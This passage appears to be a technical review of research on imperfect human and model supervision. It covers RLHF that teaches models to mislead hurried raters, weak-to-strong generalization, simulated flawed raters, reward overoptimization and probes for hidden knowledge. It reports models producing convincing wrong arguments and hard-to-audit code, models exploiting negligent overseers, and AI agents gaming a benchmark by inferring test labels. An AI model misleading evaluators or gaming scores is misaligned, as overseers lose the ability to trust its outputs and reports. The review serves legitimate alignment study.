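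The raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained model's output. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers under the two reward models, and for 90% of the students, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

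Training made the models' errors harder to catch with the raters' shortcuts. Arguments for wrong answers still contained invented or selectively quoted evidence, but they were more consistent and believable than before training. Wrong programs had fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, and their structure was harder to follow, so students relied more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, and its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

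When the researchers instead trained models directly on the reference labels, accuracy improved and the false positive rate rose much less. In this experiment, the effect of reinforcement learning depended a lot on what it rewarded, so it doesn't have to make a model more misleading.

### Stated confidence and a probe

If hurried raters were unsure about the answers that fooled them, a developer could set those labels aside. Raters in this experiment stated their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. After training, readers more often approved wrong answers with 100% confidence. When students approved wrong programs, they were mostly 75% confident, perhaps because they knew that programs for hard problems can contain hidden bugs.

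These figures are weak evidence of what raters believed, as Wen and colleagues warn. Students who claimed full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. Those who claimed 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and those who answered "unsure" earned $2. A student who saw a 50% chance of being right could therefore expect to earn $5 on average by claiming full confidence, but only $3 by claiming 75%. Readers earned the same whatever confidence they stated. The students often chose 75% anyway, so they weren't simply maximizing their pay, but we can't tell from their choices how sure they were.

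Wen and colleagues also tested whether a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could detect their model's wrong programs. They adapted the method from earlier work on "sleeper agents," models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears. The original method builds its probe from a pair of examples in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. That probe detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. The researchers replaced it with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best did little better than chance on their own model's programs.

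One possible explanation is that a sleeper agent has learned two distinct ways of behaving, whereas a model rewarded for passing two easy tests may have no internal signal that separates its correct programs from its faulty ones. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. It covers one kind of probe on a seven-billion-parameter model, and a probe trained on programs labeled correct or faulty might do better.

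### The 2026 reanalysis

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the reading experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR 2026). They found that the reward models had received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. The model being trained saw fewer than 500 of the story's roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces). GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. A model without that information can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without the story can't check the answer, so training can reward little besides persuasive argument.

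Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result with the general reward model, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the story again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve.

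Wen and colleagues replied that they had intended the information to be incomplete, since real raters can't check long documents either. That is a fair description of many raters, but their paper presented the setup as standard practice and didn't mention that the stories were cut or that the reward model saw no story at all. A developer who could show both models the story would normally do so.

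The critique weakens the claim about ordinary RLHF more than the claim about timed raters. Those raters had the story and approved about two thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how the same raters would have judged the repaired model. They also did not test the task-specific reward model. The programming result is better supported, although the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones.

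Training a model on the truth can also make its solutions hard to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer to grade-school math problems, and people with limited time found its solutions hard to judge. They then rewarded solutions for being both correct and convincing to a smaller model, which they trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As this training went on, people with limited time judged the solutions more accurately. When they rewarded a model for wrong solutions that convinced the smaller one, people's accuracy fell. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the model trained to be both correct and convincing solved fewer problems, 60% against 80% for the one trained only to be correct. The 2026 paper proposes having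 one model solve the problems and another rewrite the solutions so that they are easy to check.

### What varying the limit would show

Each reading experiment used only one time limit, and comparing the experiments does not show how errors depend on time. The last column below corrects accuracy for guessing by estimating the share of questions whose answers raters knew, assuming they guessed on all the rest.

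| Experiment | Time with the text | Options | Accuracy | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 40 seconds | 4 | 48.2% | 31% |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn debate study, story alone | 90 seconds | 2 | 62.5–70.2% | 25–40% |
| Wen and colleagues, before training | 3 minutes | 2 | 57.1–59.2% | 14–18% |
| Bowman and colleagues, person alone | 5 minutes | 4 | 48.6% | 31% |

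Raters given five minutes did no better than raters given 40 seconds, probably because the studies also differed in other ways. Pang and colleagues' workers had practiced for several rounds and earned a bonus for each right answer. Bowman and colleagues didn't pay for accuracy and left out their best unaided reader. Wen and colleagues' raters had to spend part of their three minutes reading a model's argument, often for the wrong answer.

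A better test would randomly assign comparable raters to answer the same questions with different time limits, such as one minute, three minutes, ten minutes or no limit, and have several people judge each question at each limit. If short limits only make people guess, their errors should differ from rater to rater and disappear as the limit increases. If an argument misleads them, raters with the same limit should make the same errors. A little extra time might even lead to more errors, because raters would finish reading the argument before they had time to check it.

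Running the same test on outputs from before and after training would show how much of Wen and colleagues' effect depends on haste. If the false positive rate were 24 points higher after training with a three-minute limit but no higher without a limit, slower evaluation would be enough to catch the problem, at least on a sample of the outputs. If the difference persisted without a limit, raters would be persuaded by the wrong arguments even after reading the whole story, and giving them more time wouldn't help. Researchers could also train a separate reward model on the labels from each limit, which would show how far a developer can cut rating time before the errors change what the model learns.

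## Using a weaker model as the labeler

A small language model can replace the hurried reader as the labeler. Its handicap is lower capability, which researchers adjust by choosing the model's size. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used this design in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study what a strong model learns from a less capable labeler. Their models shared GPT-4's general architecture, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

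### The procedure and its score

1. Researchers train a small model on the reference labels for half of a dataset. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor labels the other half. On yes-or-no questions, each label is a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.
3. Researchers train a larger model, the student, on these weak labels alone.
4. They train another copy of the larger model on reference labels. Its accuracy, called the ceiling, is an estimate of what the larger model can do with good labels.
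5. They test all three models on new questions, using reference labels.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one image-recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 network that classified 56.6% of the images correctly. The student, a newer model, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on reference labels. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a PGR of 0.42. A student that only matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

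PGR is a poor way to compare different students. When Burns and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller student, it reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%. It therefore recovered a larger share of a much smaller gap, with a PGR of 0.58.

### Results from 2023

The main experiments covered three kinds of task. The researchers turned 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. They also had models find the best move in chess puzzles and predict which of two chatbot answers human raters had preferred. This last task, reward modeling, used the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Its reference labels are the raters' choices, so they include the raters' mistakes.

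| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement |

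On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but not always because the labels helped. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors chose worse moves than the same model without any training on puzzles, so they beat their supervisors only because they had started out better.

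The reward modeling result was the worst of the three, and it bears most directly on RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They measured the reward models' accuracy but did not train anything with them, so the experiment leaves out the further damage a model can do by learning to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

### Letting the student disagree

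Plain training pulls the student toward the supervisor's label even when the student has good reason to think it wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer. Let f be the student's probability that the answer is yes, w the weak label, and f̂ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The loss is

L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂),

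where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a predicted probability is from its target. This is equivalent to training the student toward a single mixed target, (1 − α)w + αf̂.

Suppose the weak label gives a 30% chance of yes and the student gives 90%. Training on the weak label alone pulls the student toward 0.3. With α = 0.75, the student's yes counts as 1 and the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer. The researchers raised α from 0 to its full value (0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others) over the first fifth of training, so the student could learn the task from the weak labels before relying on its own answers.

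With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was only slightly more capable than its supervisor, the confidence loss did a little worse than plain training. This makes sense, because the extra term reinforces the student's wrong answers as well as its right ones. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so overruling the supervisor improves accuracy only if the student is right in more than half of those cases.

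The method also used the proportion of yes answers in the data. The researchers had balanced the datasets themselves, and they set the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each training batch counted as yes. They report that this made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few. A developer who didn't know the true proportion would have to estimate it from the weak labels.

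According to OpenAI's project summary, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the method did not work on ChatGPT preference data. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, repeated the language experiments with open models, using a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. Students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, but its average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This doesn't conflict with the large effect that Burns and colleagues saw, because that effect appeared with a much larger gap between supervisor and student.

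In chess, the weak supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which labeled new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the largest. Training in stages raised the PGR considerably in chess, slightly on language tasks, and not at all in reward modeling.

Reward modeling did improve when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the dataset, without showing it which answers the raters had preferred, and only then trained it on weak labels. This raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same preparation. When they also stopped training when the student was most accurate, the PGR reached 30% to 40%.

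A developer could not have obtained that last figure, because finding the best moment to stop required the reference labels, which a developer in this position lacks. The preparatory reading may also have revealed too much, because people or stronger models had written some of the answers, and the student could have learned from them what a good answer looks like.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

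We can measure imitation by counting how often the student and supervisor agree. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions. The student corrects 12 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes but gets 3 of the other 70 questions wrong, so it is right on 79. It agrees with the supervisor on 67 right answers and 18 wrong ones, 85 in all. A student that was always right would agree on only 70. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy shows that the student has copied some mistakes, even if the student is more accurate overall.

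Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all three kinds of task after plain training. The confidence loss reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mainly on questions that the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student agreed with the reference labels more often than with the labels it had trained on.

The student copied the supervisor more as training went on. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. Since it had not yet seen any example twice, it was learning how the supervisor tended to answer rather than memorizing individual examples. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the reference labels peaked gave a PGR 15 points higher than training to the end. It was also 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels,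 so a developer who checks only weak labels will stop at the wrong time.

Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has trouble fitting a smaller model's errors when training data is limited. Their tests with artificial error patterns, covered with the simulated raters in the next section, also suggest that errors do less harm when they are hard to imitate. Future models may imitate human errors much more easily because they will have been trained on so much human writing.

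A student model can still carry information about the right answer when it answers wrongly. The researchers used reference labels to train linear classifiers on their models' internal activations. These classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% after it had trained on weak labels, compared with 82% for a model trained fully on reference labels. Training on weak labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the classifiers'.

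### When a student can correct its teacher

A weak model's errors are mostly systematic, yet students trained on its labels correct many of them without being trained on the true labels. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how this can happen. In one of its examples, a crude teacher labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible."

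This teacher would label "an incredible waste of two hours" as positive and "a horrible waste of two hours" as negative. A student that only counts words can reproduce both labels, but one that represents sentences by their meaning will place these two close together and tend to give them the same label. If most of the reviews near a wrongly labeled one have correct labels, fitting the wrong label would make the student get those reviews wrong too, so the student gets a lower training loss by correcting the teacher's error than by copying it.

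Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan turn this argument into a bound on the student's true error. The bound depends on how well wrongly labeled examples connect to correctly labeled ones, and on how consistently the student treats similar examples. If a teacher mislabels a whole region of similar cases, those cases have no correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh the mistakes. The student may therefore be able to correct an error that raters repeat on a few scattered items, but probably not a misconception about a whole topic.

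Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to the amount by which it disagrees with its supervisor. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, and measure every distance as an average squared difference. Under their assumptions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

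If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the disagreement between student and supervisor after training is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15, with all three measured as squared distances. This bound assumes that the set of functions the student can learn includes the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Training finds the function in that set nearest to the supervisor, so the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

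This result is useful because a developer can measure disagreement without knowing the truth. However, the developer would need to know the truth to check whether the student can represent it. The convexity condition holds when only the last layer of a network is trainable, but generally not when the whole network is. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity condition by considering weighted averages of k strong models, which introduces an error term that vanishes as k grows.

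Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, also prove that the difference between the student's and supervisor's true errors is at most on the order of the square root of their disagreement. A student that disagrees a lot may therefore be much better or much worse than its supervisor. If the student has unlimited data and learns to match the weak labels perfectly, it falls back to the supervisor's level. This is the theoretical counterpart of the decline that Burns and colleagues saw during training. In Charikar and colleagues' setting, unlimited data does not cause this decline as long as the student cannot represent some of the supervisor's errors.

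### Choosing supervisors by what the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that the most accurate weak labeler may not be the best one to train a student on, because the student filters out some errors and inherits others. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 when trained on one set and 6 when trained on the other.

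These numbers could arise if the supervisor's error of 5 has a large part worth 4 and a small part worth 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can't represent the large part, it inherits only the small one, and its total error is 3. If it can represent the large part but not the small one, its total error is 6, which is worse than the supervisor's.

Comparing the supervisors doesn't settle which to use, because their disagreements, like those of the programming students, don't reveal the errors they share. Li and Cai construct two situations in which every supervisor gives the same labels in both and only the truth differs. The student does worse than the first supervisor in one situation and better in the other, but we couldn't tell the situations apart with any amount of unlabeled data.

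A few reference labels can be enough to choose between supervisors. The number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how differently they would teach the student, but it doesn't grow with the size of the student's internal representation. These results apply to students that learn by linear methods with squared error, so a developer can't use them to calculate how many labels a large language model would need. They suggest using scarce expert labels to compare the students that different raters produce, instead of only grading the raters.

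### Supervisors outside their experience

In all the experiments by Burns and colleagues described so far, the supervisor labeled the same kind of data it had trained on, but raters of AI systems often face unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label images with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of these, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

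Their remedy is to train several weak models as supervisors and let the student learn how much weight to give each. The student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree, and training then adjusts both the student and the weights. In most cases, the most accurate supervisor ended up with the most weight, although the training didn't include information about which one it was. Li and Cai's result means that this outcome can't be guaranteed without some reference labels, and the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best teacher. Still, the method worked well in practice. When supervisors trained on judgments of helpfulness labeled comparisons about harmlessness, it improved on the best alternative by about a third.

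### Reward models in 2026

The shift can also come after training, when a developer applies a reward model to conversations unlike the ones its labels came from. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested this with six preference datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. In both the Llama and Qwen families, they paired an 8-billion-parameter student with a supervisor of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each student learned from weak labels on one dataset and was then tested on the other two about the same subject.

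Some gains did not fully carry over to other datasets. A Llama student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset but by only 0.6 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Still, the paper's overall figures are less discouraging than its title. Plainly trained students beat their supervisors in 22 of the 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets and fell behind in 3 of the 12 tests on the datasets they were trained on. On unfamiliar data, they averaged 6.4 points below the ceiling, but only 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The rest remained when the student trained on reference labels, so better raters would not have removed it.

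As a remedy, Le and colleagues also propose penalizing the student when its internal representations move far from those it had before training. In the UltraFeedback example, this raised the gain on Anthropic's data from 0.6 to 4.4 points. It didn't help everywhere, and one Qwen student remained 2.6 points below its supervisor on unfamiliar data.

On their own datasets, the plainly trained Llama students had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 32% to 146%, far above the 10% in 2023. The higher figures are not much of an advance, because the supervisors were already within about two to five points of the ceiling. With one Qwen pair, the gap was less than a tenth of a point, so a gain of 0.8 points produced a PGR of about 1,000%. When the gap is this small, gains in percentage points are more informative than PGR.

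In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a larger gap, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model to label chat preferences for a 4-billion-parameter student. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of only 0.23 on test data that included unfamiliar comparisons. They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which ran their own experiments and shared their findings. The agents reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

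Some of that improvement may be specific to the test. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some picked out lucky training runs. Others worked out the true labels of individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught gaming the task, but repeated scoring can favor methods that suit one test set even without cheating.

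Results on other tasks are therefore better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. Their next-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgment, which was poor on that task.

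Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model released in 2025, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and combines that estimate with the strong model's own preference between the two answers. Accuracy rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. When they asked the base model to choose between answers, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect this was because they had it choose immediately, without reasoning first.

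## Simulated raters whose mistakes follow a chosen rule

When a small model does the labeling, researchers can count its errors but can't choose which items it mislabels. To control this, they can start from the reference labels and change some of them according to a written rule. The reward that depended on two simple tests per program was one such rule, designed to imitate hurried students. Other rules don't have to imitate anyone, and they let researchers keep a rater's accuracy fixed while changing which items it mislabels, which is hard to do with people.

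Suppose two simulated raters each mislabel 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions. One errs at random, and the other gets the longest 20% of the questions wrong. In any group of similar questions, about 80% of the random rater's labels are right, so a student that learns the most common answer for each group will eventually be right every time. A student that learns to predict the length-biased rater's labels will also get the long questions wrong and stay at 80%. If training on reference labels would give 100%, the PGR is 1 with the random rater and 0 with the length-biased one.

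The same reason explains why Li and Cai's students had errors of 3 and 6 although their supervisors were equally accurate. Li and Cai also show that weighting several supervisors by accuracy can be worse than the best choice, with no upper limit on the relative loss. This weighting almost ignores a supervisor with large errors, even when the student would have filtered those errors out.

### Moving the errors without changing their number

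Burns and colleagues tried several rules on their language datasets. Each time, they flipped just enough reference labels to match the error rate of a real weak supervisor. They flipped the labels of:

- questions picked at random
- the longest questions, or the shortest
- the questions on which a strong model trained on reference labels was least confident
- the questions that this strong model got right with the most confidence.

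The last rule is hostile by design, because every wrong label contradicts something the student could easily have learned.

The students' results varied widely, although every set of labels contained the same number of errors. When the errors were on the longest questions, students began copying them much sooner than they copied a real weak supervisor's errors, presumably because length is easy to detect. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, since there was no pattern to copy.

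The researchers then built a case in which the student could predict every error. They ran science questions through a mid-sized model and recorded the list of numbers that represented each question inside it. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first part of the list, and the student was a linear classifier that used all of it. The student could therefore copy the supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra numbers, and it nearly did. It was only slightly more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.

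When the researchers replaced the supervisor's labels with reference labels, some randomly flipped to match the supervisor's accuracy, the student became substantially more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was then about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

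When Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of a real weak model's labels, students copied the labels less closely early in training but were no more accurate at the end.

In the most extreme test, the researchers put the weak model's label in every prompt and then asked the student for its own answer. The student could therefore match its training labels by copying them from the prompt. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but results varied so much (±0.108) that the 0.046 average is indistinguishable from zero.

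These rules give researchers complete control over the errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that a student will correct. Random flips are the clearest example. They are very unlike human mistakes, and a training method that works with them has passed only an easy test. Printing the verdict in the prompt is just as artificial, but it makes the errors easy for the student to copy. Real raters' errors probably fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on how well the student can predict people.

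### A reward model that plays the truth

Open-ended chatbot answers have no answer key to alter, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model's scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized answers against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one. Collecting that many judgments from people would have been very expensive.

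One way to optimize answers is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. They measured how far this moves the output from the model's ordinary answers with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed the formula

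gold score = d(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The score rises until d = a/(2b) and then falls. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that would lower the true score even as the small reward model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues picked the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

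Every label in this experiment was correct, so the decline came from what the small reward models failed to learn. Gao and colleagues show that random noise in the small models' scores would not explain it. If a small model's score were the true score plus independent noise of the same variance, and both were normally distributed, the true score would rise half as much as the small model's score and would never fall. They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better during training, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

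More labels raised the gold score and reduced the decline, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

This design gives precise measurements but leaves out the rater's mistakes. The same gold model supplies the labels and the final evaluation, so its labels can't be wrong. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because real labelers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so a small model may imitate a gold model more easily than it would people.

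### Errors on near-ties

To add wrong labels to this design, researchers can make the gold model's choices partly random. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set the probability of a correct label to

P(correct) = σ(β × Δr),

where Δr is the size of the gap between the two answers' gold scores and β is the rater's ability. If β is 0, the rater flips a coin, and if it is very large, the rater is almost always right. The table shows the chance of a correct label for two different gaps.

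| Rater's ability | Nearly equal answers (Δr = 0.2) | Clearly different answers (Δr = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 52% | 82% |
| β = 1 | 55% | 95% |
| β = 5 | 73% | almost 100% |

This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to the rater. Sun and colleagues show that a person chosen at random from a group is right with the same probability if each person adds a personal leaning to the true value of each answer and picks the higher total, and if the differences between leanings follow a logistic distribution. The leanings rarely change the choice when one answer is much better, but they often decide a near-tie.

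The error rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as the rater. A rater with β = 1 labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly when the values of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and 84% when the standard deviation is about 3.2. When Sun and colleagues trained reward models on only the two middle-ranked answers out of ten for each prompt, the models often couldn't pick out better answers at all. Comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to differ more in value, helped substantially.

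They also varied β from 0.5 to 10, which lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models worked best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, their performance fell more than that of a simpler classifier that predicts, for each answer separately, whether it won its comparison.

Even a lot of this noise may not change how reward models benefit from more data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score these models could reach grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Adding noise with β = 1 changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels, but a curve of the same shape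 still fitted well. For the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation instead of 99%. The fit doesn't measure how much the noise lowered the scores.

This kind of noise puts most errors where a reward model would be unsure anyway. Suppose raters have β = 1 and a reward model has learned their choice probabilities exactly. For the nearly equal answers in the table, the model gives the better one a 55% chance of being chosen, and raters mislabel 45% of such pairs. For the clearly different answers, the model gives the better one a 95% chance, and raters mislabel 5%. If half the pairs are of each type, 90% of the errors are on near-ties. Using the model's uncertainty about each pair to flag wrong labels gives an AUROC of 0.77. The model reaches this score only by identifying close comparisons, without detecting which of their labels are wrong.

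Under this formula, raters are never more likely to be wrong than right, because σ(β × Δr) can't fall below 0.5. In the earlier software-installation example, raters who saw only a log chose the worse of two outcomes 88% of the time, and no value of β can reproduce that. This noise is more realistic than random flips because people find near-ties harder. But it leaves out every case in which most raters agree on the wrong answer, and collecting more labels can't correct those errors.

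### Flawed overseers in a word game

Another way to simulate a rater is to write a faulty judging procedure. Researchers did this with a simplified version of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another pick the good words and avoid the bad ones. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave the clues. A fixed program guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it reached a bad word. The true score was the number of good words it guessed, out of six.

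A reference overseer calculated this score exactly. It found the bad word most similar to the clue and counted the good words that were more similar still. The researchers then built three flaws into copies of this procedure:

- The lazy overseer ignored two of the six good words, so it sometimes scored a clue too low.
- The negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, so it sometimes scored a clue too high.
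- The biased overseer looked at every word but halved the similarity of two bad words, which also made some scores too high.

They trained a separate model with each overseer's score as the reward. They then repeated the training with an added incentive to score well with the flawed overseer and badly with the reference overseer.

| Overseer | True score | Overseer's score | True score with added incentive | Overseer's score with added incentive |
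|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Lazy | 3.06 | 2.40 | 2.71 | 2.30 |
| Negligent | 2.78 | 4.22 | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| Biased | 2.69 | 4.26 | 1.46 | 3.94 |

Even without the added incentive, training led the models to exploit negligence and bias. When an overseer skips or discounts a bad word, a clue close to that word looks better than it is. The overseers ended up scoring the models about one and a half words too high. During training, the models' true scores leveled off while the overseers' scores kept rising. Laziness did less harm because it only made good clues look worse.

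The added incentive was a stress test. With the negligent overseer, it lowered the true score by 1.05 words but the overseer's score by only 0.22, a drop the overseer would hardly have noticed. No developer would train a useful model this way, but the test reveals weaknesses that might appear only later in ordinary training.

The researchers also tried two forms of assistance. In one, the model listed the good words its clue was meant for, so the overseer no longer had to search for them. This removed the effect of laziness. In the other, a second model could also object by naming a bad word that the program would guess too early. This removed the effect of negligence as well, and the true score reached 2.95. Neither helped against bias, because the biased overseer still misjudged a word's similarity even after a model had pointed the word out.

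Because the researchers wrote the flaws in code, they could confirm that the assistance removed laziness and negligence completely. But the code guaranteed that result, because the assisted overseers no longer performed the faulty step. A person who skims a long contract might also skim a written objection to it. The experiment is better evidence about what happens in training when overseers have a known flaw than about how well the assistance would work for people.

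### Models that err for one named person

All these simulated raters judge another model's work. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, instead trained models to reproduce someone's errors. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained Bob. Under Bob's rules, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, and a sentence contradicts another if it contains a word such as "not" or "never." They wrote 12 sets of questions and trained eight models on each, for a total of 96 quirky models.

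The researchers tested whether a model still represents the right answer internally when it gives Bob's. To imitate a developer who can check only easy answers, they trained probes on the models' activations for Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The best type of probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on Bob's labels reached 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's questions reached 0.87, so the best type recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. Probes on the models' middle layers were the most reliable, while those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's answers instead.

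Mallen and colleagues also built a detector trained only on the probes' readings from Alice's easy questions. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Some of that could come from the name itself, which is in every prompt. But the detector reached only 0.79 to 0.88 on three sets of questions where the models didn't behave very differently for Alice and Bob, so it was evidently responding to the change in behavior as well.

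Quirky models give researchers unusual control, because researchers can ask the same question with either name and get both the error and the right answer. This contrast also makes the models unrealistic, because it comes from direct training on correct answers for Alice, which a model trained only on mistaken labels would not have. The probes are also sensitive to wording. With one model, varying the phrasing of the questions lowered the average share of the gap that the probes recovered, from 63% to 41%.

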